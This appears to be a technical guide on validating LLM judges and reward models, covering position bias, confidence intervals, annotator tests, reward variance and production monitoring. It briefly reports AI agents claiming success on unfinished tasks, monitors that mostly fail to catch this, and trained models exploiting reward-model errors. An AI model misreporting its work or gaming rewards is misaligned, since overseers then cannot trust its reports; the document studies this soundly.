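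One remedy for position bias is to put the responses in random order. Over many items the bias then favours neither side, but individual verdicts are no more reliable. The other remedy is to judge every pair in both orders, as JudgeBench does, and count contradictory verdicts as wrong. In JudgeBench's scoring, a correct verdict in one order and a tie in the other still earns credit, but two ties don't.

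This rule changes what "random" means. Here is how four judges with no information about the responses would score.

| Judge | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Flips a new coin for every verdict | 25% |
| Always picks the first response | 0% |
| Always declares a tie | 0% |
| Picks a response at random and sticks to it in both orders | 50% |

More generally, suppose a judge never declares a tie, contradicts itself on a share f of the pairs, and is right on a share q of the others. Its score is (1 − f) × q, and an uninformed judge with the same f would score (1 − f)/2.

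Tan and colleagues report that most of the fine-tuned judges they tested on JudgeBench scored significantly below the random baseline, which they put at 50%. One of these, Prometheus 2 7B, scored 34.9%. Its verdicts were inconsistent on 183 of the 350 pairs, and an equally inconsistent judge that guessed on the rest would have scored about 24%. On the other 167 pairs, Prometheus picked the correct response 122 times, or 73%. It could often recognise the better response, but it frequently lost the point because its verdict changed with the order of the responses or was malformed.

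Other low scores have different causes. PandaLM scored 13.1% mainly because it declared a tie in 479 of its 700 judgments. PandaLM and JudgeLM can also read only 2,048 tokens, so the researchers had to cut off the beginnings of long responses, including some of the reasoning.

GPT-4o-mini's score of exactly 50.0% seems to reflect inconsistent verdicts rather than guessing. *Reliability without Validity* tested the same model on the same pairs with a different prompt, and found that it was right 67.6% of the time when it saw each pair in a single order, but changed its verdict on 38% of pairs when the order was swapped. Counting those pairs as wrong, instead of half right, gives a predicted two-order score of 48.6%, close to what Tan and colleagues found. The same figures imply that GPT-4o-mini was right on about 78% of the pairs where its verdict stayed the same.

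The same judge can therefore score 68% under single-order scoring and 50% under two-order scoring. Anyone comparing JudgeBench results from different papers should check which rule each paper used.

An evaluator can have little average position bias and still reverse many of its verdicts when the order of the responses changes, so the share of reversals needs to be measured separately. *Reliability without Validity* defines bias as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that go to the first response. By that measure, MiniMax M2.7 had a bias of only 2 points on MT-Bench, but it reversed 18% of its verdicts when the order changed. Some reversals favoured the first response and others the second, so they cancelled out in the average.

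### Margins of error

For an evaluator that is right on a share p of n independent items, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n].

GPT-4o scored 57% on the 350 JudgeBench pairs, with a margin of error of about 5 points. It scored 75% on the 56 maths pairs, but with a margin of about 11 points, so its true accuracy in maths could plausibly be between 64% and 86%. Differences of a few points within a single JudgeBench category therefore mean very little.

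The formula fails near 0% and 100%. It gives a margin of zero for o3-mini, which judged all 42 coding pairs correctly. The Wilson interval, which works better at the extremes, runs from 92% to 100%.

Tan and colleagues checked the effect of sample size by expanding the knowledge category from 154 pairs to 770. The six models they tested kept the same ranking, but GPT-4o fell from 50.6% to 46.5% and Claude 3 Haiku rose from 35.1% to 39.4%. Both changes are well within the 8-point margin for 154 pairs.

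These margins assume the items are independent. MT-Bench has thousands of comparisons but only 80 questions, and a judge's error on one question will tend to recur in every comparison that uses it. The usual solution is a bootstrap that draws whole questions at random, with replacement, and recalculates the score each time. After a thousand or so repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the 95% confidence interval. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* resamples prompts this way.

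Rankings need the same caution. In *Reliability without Validity*, Llama 3.3 70B fell 14 places, from fifth on MT-Bench to near the bottom on JudgeBench. But neighbouring judges among the 21 on MT-Bench differed by less than 0.01 in κ on average. The study gives no confidence intervals, but the margin of error on each κ is about 0.03 even if all the comparisons are independent, and about a dozen other judges scored within that margin of Llama. Llama did perform poorly on JudgeBench, where its κ was 0.28 and the best was 0.88, but there is little reason to believe that it was the fifth-best judge on MT-Bench.

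#### Comparing two evaluators on the same items

Two evaluators with overlapping margins may still differ reliably. If both judged the same items, the items on which both were right or both were wrong say nothing about which is better. Let b be the number of items that only the first got right, and c the number that only the second got right. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, with a 95% margin of

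1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n.

Suppose one evaluator is right on 210 of 350 pairs and another on 189, a difference of 6 points. Treating the scores as independent gives a margin of error of 7.3 points, so the difference could be luck. If the evaluators differ on only 63 pairs, with the first right on b = 42 of them and the second on c = 21, the paired margin is 4.4 points, and the first evaluator is very probably better. If they differ on 143 pairs, with b = 82 and c = 61, the paired margin is 6.7 points, and the difference could still be luck. Readers can't calculate the paired margin from two published percentages, which is a good reason to release the verdict on every item.

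#### What repeated runs add

Rerunning the judge shows how much its verdicts vary, but doesn't add items to the dataset. Suppose a judge scores 57% on 350 pairs, and on 10% of them, one run is right and another is wrong. Averaging an unlimited number of runs would reduce the margin of error only from 5.2 percentage points to 4.6, because most of the uncertainty comes from which pairs are in the dataset.

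A repeatable verdict is not necessarily a good one. In *Reliability without Validity*, Qwen3 8B had nearly perfect reliability across repeated runs on MT-Bench (0.992, where 1 is perfect) but also the strongest position bias of the 21 judges, so it kept making the same choices even when they depended on the order of the answers.

Taking a majority vote over several runs creates a new evaluator, which needs its own score. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for software specifications, a single judgment agreed with one human reviewer 91.3% of the time and with another 88.5% of the time. The majority of nine judgments agreed with them 92.4% and 89.7% of the time. A team that plans to run the evaluator only once per response should report its single-judgment accuracy.

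### Can the judge replace a human annotator?

None of these measures has a fixed passing score. In *JudgeArena*, Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) found that the best judges reached a κ of only 0.17 on human votes between strong chatbots. The researchers did little better, reaching 0.2 when they labelled 200 such comparisons themselves.

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose testing whether the judge represents a group of human annotators about as well as one of the group's own members does.

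1. At least three people label a random sample of items, typically 50 to 100, and the judge labels the same items.
2. Set one annotator aside. For each item, calculate what share of the remaining annotators gave the same label as the judge, and what share gave the same label as the person set aside. (For numerical ratings, use the distance from the others' ratings.)
3. Find the share of items on which the judge matches the others at least as well as the person does, and the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the judge does. Items where they do equally well count towards both.
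4. Use a t-test to check whether the judge's share is greater than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the lower cost of using a model. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
5. Repeat this for every annotator and correct for the number of tests.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Suppose there are 100 items and three experts. With one expert set aside, the judge is closer to the other two on 12 items, the expert is closer on 20, and they tie on 68. Counting ties for both, the judge scores 80% and the expert 88%. With ε at 0.2, the judge only has to beat 68%, which it does significantly (p ≈ 0.02). If the results are the same for the other two experts, the judge passes, even though each expert was closer to the group more often than the judge was. With ε at 0.1, it would fail. A pass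 therefore means that the judge is not worse than the experts by more than ε, so readers need to know the value of ε.

The test assumes that the group's labels approximate the truth well, that the sample resembles the items the judge will label later, and that the annotators are competent. A judge can match a careless group more easily, so Calderon and colleagues want researchers to report how well the annotators agreed with one another.

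Unequal classes are a problem here too. In SummEval, the set of news summaries, human annotators gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Like the evaluator that accepts everything, the small model Mistral 7B gave mostly top scores and passed the test for consistency, though its ratings across SummEval correlated at only 0.12 with the human ones. The paper suggests giving rare labels more weight.

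An evaluator can fail the test because there is too little data. None of the six models in the main experiment passed on MT-Bench, although GPT-4o matched the majority label 68% of the time and pairs of annotators agreed 66% of the time. Each item had only about two human labels, so setting one annotator aside usually left just one to compare with.

If a judge passes the test, a team can use it in place of one more annotator from the same pool, but only with the same prompt and to rate the same quality on the same kind of item. For example, on images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape. Passing does not justify skipping further checks when the items change.

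Many datasets can't support the test because crowdworkers label only a few items each or nobody recorded who gave which label. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for many labels from each identified annotator. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's label, and checks whether disagreement among the three labels rises by more than 10%. In simulations with 200 items, it passed 98% of judges that were more accurate than the humans and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate.

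One real dataset, made up of small photographs, had independent correct labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average annotator passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But when people barely agree, even a judge that answers at random can pass, so the researchers recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2 on Krippendorff's α, a measure similar to κ.

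### Separating the prompt from the model

Every score in this section is for a model with a particular prompt and settings. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o scored 50.9% with a plain prompt and 56.6% with the Arena-Hard prompt, which has the judge write its own answer first. Llama 3.1 405B scored 56.9% with the Arena-Hard prompt. Comparing that score with GPT-4o's plain-prompt score would make Llama look 6 points better, but nearly all of the difference would come from the prompt.

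An unsuitable prompt can hide a model's ability completely. Tan and colleagues tried the same two prompts on Mistral 7B, the base model of Prometheus 2 7B. With the plain prompt, it scored 7.4% and chose the first response in 624 of 700 judgments. With the other, it scored 6.6% and declared a tie in 618. Tan and colleagues take the comparison with Prometheus as a sign that fine-tuned judges outperform prompted ones. Prometheus did return more useful verdicts, but the base model made hardly any real choices with either prompt, so its scores can't show how well it tells good responses from bad ones.

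The prompt doesn't always have a large effect. Lushtaku and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash had a κ of 0.17 with their tuned prompt and 0.16 with the Arena-Hard prompt, a difference well within the margin of error. To find out how much the prompt matters, a team can test every model with each prompt it is considering. It should then choose the best prompt for each model on one set of items and report the score on another. In the experiments by Omar and colleagues, judges passed in 71 of 201 cases with a standard prompt and in 95 when each judge could use whichever prompt worked best. The second figure is probably a little too high, since each judge had up to five chances on the same items.

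An evaluator's score also depends on its settings. *Reliability without Validity* turned off or limited the built-in reasoning of models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to make the comparison more even. Its results are therefore a poor guide to how these models judge with reasoning switched on, which is how many teams would use them.

Researchers who publish a score should include the full prompt, the exact model version and the date, because companies can change a hosted model without notice. They should also report the temperature, reasoning setting, input and output length limits, number of runs and how they combined those runs. JudgeArena saves most of this automatically with each run.

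The rules for ties and unusable outputs are easy to forget and can change a score more than the choice of model does. When swapping the order of two responses changes a judge's verdict, Zheng and colleagues record a tie, while Tan and colleagues record an error. One version of Prometheus 2 returned no usable verdict in 246 of 700 judgments. Suppose a judge returns a verdict on 65% of items and is right on 80% of those. Its accuracy is 80% if the researchers drop the unusable outputs and 52% if they count them as wrong. Counting them as wrong is the better default because a team that relies on the judge will get no verdict on those items either. The report should still give the number of ties and unusable outputs so that readers can apply a different rule.

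## Checking that the score predicts performance in use

An evaluator benchmark is useful if the evaluators that score best on it also perform best in practice, whether they are ranking systems, choosing among samples, supplying rewards for training or monitoring a product. A benchmark can predict performance well for one of these tasks and badly for another.

### Ranking similar systems

Developers often use an automatic evaluator to check whether a small change improved their model. The usual evidence that an evaluator is reliable is that its ranking of a few dozen public models closely matches the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena. But those models differ far more in strength than two versions of one model do. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) tested how well evaluators compare models that are closer in strength.

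They measure agreement with Kendall's τ. If the evaluator and people order P pairs of systems the same way and Q pairs differently, with no ties, then

τ = (P − Q) / (P + Q).

Suppose people rank five similar systems A, B, C, D, E, and an evaluator ranks them C, E, A, B, D. It agrees with people on five of the ten pairs, so τ is 0, no better than guessing. Now add three very weak systems, which the evaluator puts at the bottom in the right order. They create 18 new pairs, all ordered correctly, and τ rises to (23 − 5)/28, or 0.64. With five weak systems it would be 0.78, even though the evaluator still ranks the original five no better than chance.

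Xu and colleagues' delta analysis recalculates τ without the easy pairs, keeping only pairs of systems whose evaluator scores differ by less than a chosen margin. The most relevant margin is the improvement that recent papers typically report, about 2 points for the evaluators in this table.

| Evaluator | All pairs | Under 10 points apart | Under 5 | Under 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-controlled) | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
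| MixEval-Hard | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.87 means that AlpacaEval orders about 93% of pairs as people do. A τ of 0.20 means that it orders 60% of pairs as people do, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This matters because, by Xu and colleagues' count, more than 90% of recent papers on preference optimisation report results only from AlpacaEval.

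The low values are partly due to uncertainty in the human rankings of close systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were 8 rating points apart on Chatbot Arena, which means that people would prefer Claude's response only about 51% of the time. Restricting the comparison to small score gaps also leaves few pairs. WildBench's τ of 0.46 for gaps under 2 points is higher than the others', but the published scores show that it comes from just 11 pairs, eight in the right order and three in the wrong one. There is strong evidence that a 2-point gain means little, but much weaker evidence about which evaluator ranks close pairs best.

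Xu and colleagues use a stratified analysis to find the range of system ability in which an evaluator works. They sort the systems into four tiers by human rating, then calculate the average difference between the evaluator's ranks and the human ranks within each tier. They are interested in evaluators like AlpacaEval, which score a system by how often the judge prefers its responses to those of one fixed reference model. If the reference is much stronger than two weak systems, both will lose nearly every comparison and get almost the same score.

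This problem appears even when people do the judging. Xu and colleagues took 55,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena and ranked systems using only their contests against a single reference. With GPT-4 Preview, AlpacaEval's standard reference, the τ with the full human ranking was 0.40, though using one reference discards most of the votes, which would lower τ anyway. GPT-4 Preview was the best of ten references for separating systems in the top tier but did poorly in the other three. With a language model as the judge, none of the four tiers of reference models solved the problem, and the average τ for gaps under 2 points was between −0.01 and 0.14.

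A narrow confidence interval doesn't make a ranking valid. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) argue that judge-based benchmarks can produce confident rankings that are largely noise. They found that judges on Arena-Hard departed severely from the criteria they were supposed to apply. Adding questions would narrow the interval but wouldn't make the judges follow the criteria.

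A team that wants to detect small improvements should validate its evaluator on similarly small differences, such as those between successive versions of its own model that people have already compared.

### Choosing among samples

When an evaluator's job is to pick the best of several responses, the simplest test is to let it pick and measure the quality of the responses it chooses. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced JETTS, a benchmark that does this with ten judges (7 to 70 billion parameters) and eight generators on maths, code and instruction-following tasks.

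In the reranking test, each generator writes ten responses to a question. One is its greedy response, for which it takes the most likely token at every step, and the other nine are random samples. The judge's score is its normalised helpfulness,

h = (p_judge − p_greedy) / (p_best − p_greedy),

where p_judge is the average performance of the responses it picks, p_greedy that of the greedy responses, and p_best what a perfect judge would achieve. If greedy responses are right 60% of the time, a perfect judge would reach 80% and the actual judge reaches 64%, then h is 0.2. A negative value means that the team would have done better without the judge.

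| Evaluator | Helpfulness in reranking |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 |
| Best reward model | 0.113 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | −0.107 |
| Random choice | −0.193 |

Even the best judge achieved less than a fifth of the possible improvement. In reranking, the 8B Skywork judge is less than a quarter as helpful as the 70B version, yet it is only 4 points less accurate on RewardBench, a conventional benchmark. A team that checked only RewardBench could miss this difference and sensibly choose the 8B version for its much lower cost. The JETTS paper suggests that RewardBench is easier because the two responses in each pair come from different generators, so style can reveal which is better.

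There were also large differences between tasks that the averages don't show. Most judges improved instruction following and, to a lesser degree, maths, but made code worse. In maths, none reliably beat a majority vote, which takes the most common final answer and needs no judge. So a team should compare its evaluator with the simplest alternative as well as with other evaluators.

The format of the verdict also mattered. Rating each response from 1 to 5 requires fewer judgments than comparing every pair, but judges gave high ratings so often that many responses tied for first place, and the most lenient judges gave all ten the same high rating. The outcome could range from very poor to nearly perfect, depending on which of the tied responses the team happened to pick.

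JETTS also tests search, in which the judge guides a response while the generator is still writing it. The generator proposes ten versions of the next line, the judge keeps the best five, and the generator continues each of those in two ways. The best judge scored 0.138, while a reward model with only 7 billion parameters, trained to score individual steps in maths, scored 0.195. Judges that were good at reranking were generally good at search. The researchers therefore recommend the reranking test, which takes much less compute, as a substitute for all evaluators except those meant specifically for judging steps.

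In the refinement test, the judge writes a critique, the generator revises its response, and the cycle repeats up to nine times before the judge picks a version. No judge's critiques produced responses that beat both the greedy response and ordinary reranking. In many critiques, the judge focused on style, praising wrong answers for being easy to follow or requesting cosmetic changes to correct ones. A judge can therefore be useful for selecting responses even if its critiques don't help the generator improve them.

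The JETTS judges date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The differences between tasks are a better reason to test each use separately.

### Supplying rewards for training

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) checked whether scores on their benchmark for reward models predict performance in two uses. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct response higher than three incorrect ones, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

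The RewardBench 2 score is a good guide to how well a reward model selects among responses. The researchers had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to questions from seven other tests, and the models' average results correlated at 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. The models ranged widely in quality, which raises the correlation, so it is good evidence that the benchmark separates weak reward models from strong ones, but not that a 2-point lead matters.

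The benchmark was much less informative for reinforcement learning, where a better score made little difference above a fairly low threshold. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter model with PPO, a standard algorithm that makes highly rewarded responses more likely. The model started with an average of 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models that scored anywhere from about 50 to 68 on RewardBench 2 all raised that average to around 60.

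Some reward models with top benchmark scores hardly improved the model being trained with them. These reward models were built on a different base model from the one being trained, or had learned from different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the best reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading that reward model. High scores on other benchmarks also failed to reliably predict training results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation, among top reward models, between scores on the original RewardBench and the quality of the models trained with them.

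#### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score. Training also depends on how much higher it is. Suppose a model writes two responses to a prompt, each with probability 1/2. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each update changes the logit of a response (the number that sets its probability) in proportion to

probability × (reward − average reward).

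If one reward model gives the two responses rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, the better response gets a push of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If another gives them 0.51 and 0.49, the push is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, 40 times weaker. Both models rank the responses correctly, so both are 100% accurate.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove this more generally. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the responses a particular model is likely to write. They prove that the time needed to improve the model by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of this variance. In a simplified setting, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate reward model works faster because it gives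 one good response a far higher score than all the others.

This extreme case is a mathematical construction, but their experiments found a milder version of it. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with several reward models, using another reward model, ArmoRM, to define the true quality of a response. One of the reward models ranked every pair as ArmoRM did, but the researchers had squeezed its scores close together. This reward model improved the trained model more slowly than reward models that ranked only 59–66% of the model's own responses correctly. All the rewards were on a common scale, so the slower improvement wasn't just an effect of different units.

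After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These results come from only a handful of reward models, and the negative sign depends partly on the one that the researchers designed to be accurate but slow, so they don't suggest that accuracy is harmful. With longer training, a less accurate reward model stops helping sooner and may even make the model being trained worse, as that model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

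The source of the test responses also affects how well a score predicts performance in use. One reward model, trained only on other models' responses, was 76% accurate on that kind of response but 59% accurate on responses from the model it would be used to train. Another, trained only on responses from the model to be trained, was 63% accurate on other models' responses and 66% accurate on that model's. An ordinary benchmark would favour the first because it uses other models' responses, but the second gave better training results. In a further experiment with four public reward models, the one that gave the best results depended on which model was being trained, so no single ranking of reward models could be right for every developer.

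None of this affects best-of-N selection, where only the order of the scores counts and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

### Monitoring a product

A monitor looks for rare failures among mostly good outputs. Suppose 0.1% of outputs are bad, and an evaluator flags 95% of the bad ones and 2% of the good ones. Out of 100,000 outputs, it flags 95 of the 100 bad ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 good ones. Only 95 of its 2,093 flags, or 4.5%, are correct.

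This is an application of Bayes' rule. If p is the share of bad outputs, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are right, called precision, is

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f).

On a test set in which half the outputs are bad, the same evaluator would have a precision of 98% and a balanced accuracy of 96.5%. A team could not tell from these figures alone that more than 95% of the evaluator's flags in use will be false. Catching every bad output would raise precision in use only to 4.8%. To make half of the flags right, the team would have to cut the false alarm rate from 2% to below 0.1%.

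MagicSchool, a company whose AI tools serve millions of teachers, had this problem. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes its 21 evaluators, each of which looks for one kind of failure, such as false facts, excessive praise or text that is too hard for the pupils. The evaluators send cases to analysts, who decide whether the product needs to change, but don't block anything themselves. Over six months, they reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second model failed to confirm 94% of the reported failures.

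The company made three changes:

- It ran most evaluators several times on each case and flagged the case only if every run failed it.
- It chose a judge model separately for each evaluator.
- It rewrote many of the instructions so that only clear or pervasive failures counted. For example, the evaluator for excessive praise had flagged any response with three praising phrases close together, even if the response also corrected the pupil's work.

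On 2,482 synthetic test cases, the revised evaluators raised 88 flags, down from 4,002. Correct flags rose from 24 to 43, so precision went from 0.6% to 48.9%. To make sure that the revised evaluators could still detect failures, the researchers also wrote 570 cases with severe, obvious ones. The evaluators caught all of them.

The fall in false alarms is too large to be due to chance, but the exact figures are probably optimistic. The researchers tuned the evaluators on the same 2,482 cases that they used to measure the improvement. They checked the original flags partly with fixed rules and the later ones entirely by hand. Some evaluators had as few as 12 severe cases, and results on severe cases don't show how well the evaluators catch moderate failures, which a stricter rule is more likely to miss. The study also can't show which of the three changes contributed most to the fall in false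 alarms.

Requiring unanimous runs helps less when an evaluator repeats its mistakes, as models tend to do. If the evaluator in the Bayes example made independent mistakes in each run, requiring three runs to agree would lower its false alarm rate to 0.0008% and its detection rate to 86%, and 99% of its flags would be right. But if a tenth of its false alarms recur in every run, the false alarm rate can't fall below 0.2%, and at most about a third of its flags can be right.

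The opposite rule can work better when the goal is to estimate each generator's quality accurately rather than to save analysts' time. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, deals with judges that accept too many bad outputs. Rejecting an output whenever at least four of 14 judges rejected it cut the largest error in the quality estimates to 2.8%, compared with 14.8% for a majority vote. A statistical correction based on about 200 hours of human labelling cut it to 1.2%.

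Analysts can review only a limited number of cases, so a fair way to compare monitors is to have each flag the same share. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared monitors this way on AI agents that report success on tasks they haven't completed. When each monitor flagged 10% of cases, the best language model judge found 13% of the false successes, hardly more than the 10% that random flagging would find. A small conventional classifier trained for the task found 72% and ran thousands of times faster. Half of the cases it flagged were false successes.

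### Testing an evaluator for its intended use

In October 2026 Google published guidance on auditing judges, which Lagonsin (2026) summarises in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. Google recommends scoring the same output repeatedly to see how much the score varies, comparing the judge with human experts using a chance-corrected measure, and using several judges, either with one criterion each or with at least two models scoring the same output. It also warns that a lenient judge can look accurate when most test items are good.

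These three checks are a good way to find a bad judge, but a judge could pass them all and still fail in use. Even a chance-corrected measure such as κ depends on the share of bad outputs, so a good result on a balanced test set may not hold for a product that rarely fails. According to Lagonsin, Google also suggests that agreement between models can help teams spot deteriorating evaluations without immediate human review. This method misses mistakes the models share, and the judges in Mikhailov and colleagues' study agreed with one another more than with people.

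What to measure in a test depends on the decision the evaluator will inform. For ranking, it is the share of close pairs that the evaluator orders correctly. For selection, it is how much better the chosen responses are than the greedy response or a majority vote. For training, it is the quality of the trained model, as judged by people or by a measure not used in the training. For monitoring, it is the precision and the number of missed failures at a volume of flags that reviewers can handle.

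The team then sets aside evidence from that use and doesn't look at it while adjusting the prompt or the threshold. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* similarly recommends refining the judge until it matches human labels, then testing it on new inputs. These should come from the product where possible. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) shows why in a study of judges that look for omissions in AI-written clinical notes. One rule had a false alarm rate of 2.7% on the benchmark and 22.4% on notes from actual use. Detection also rose, from 25% to 52%, so the rule was behaving like a much stricter one. Some of the extra alarms may have been real omissions that the reference check missed, but a team that had planned its reviewers' workload around the benchmark would have had far too many alarms to review.

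Rare failures make it hard to collect this evidence. If 0.1% of outputs are bad, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about one. Precision is easy to measure, because reviewers can check a sample of the flagged outputs, but missed failures are much harder to count. An evaluator that detects 95% of failures leaves about one bad output in 20,000 among those it doesn't flag. To confirm a rate that low, reviewers would have to read about 60,000 unflagged outputs without finding a failure. Most teams will have to rely on planted failures, as MagicSchool did, and on user complaints. They should treat the resulting detection rate as optimistic, since planted failures are often easier to catch than real ones.

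To find out whether a public benchmark can replace some of this work, a team can rank several evaluators by their benchmark scores and again by their results in use. Two or three evaluators are too few, because even if the benchmark were irrelevant, three would come out in the same order one time in six. With five, the chance of an identical order is 1 in 120, and the chance that the orders differ by at most one swap between neighbours is about 4%. If the orders match, the team can use the benchmark to shortlist new evaluators, though it should still test the shortlisted ones directly when their scores are close. If the orders differ, the team should rely on the results in use.

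The test needs repeating when either the generator or the evaluator changes. A judge that catches a weak model's errors may miss most of a stronger model's. At MagicSchool, a vendor's upgrade to one judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, and the company had to investigate before it knew that the product hadn't become worse. Rescoring a fixed set of old responses with known verdicts makes such a change quick to diagnose. If the scores on those responses have moved, the evaluator has changed; if they haven't, the cause is probably in the new outputs.

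In reinforcement learning, the generator changes with every update, so testing the reward model once before training isn't enough. Developers can sample responses from the generator at intervals during training, have people or a separate evaluator label them, and check whether the reward model still ranks them correctly and gives them clearly different scores.
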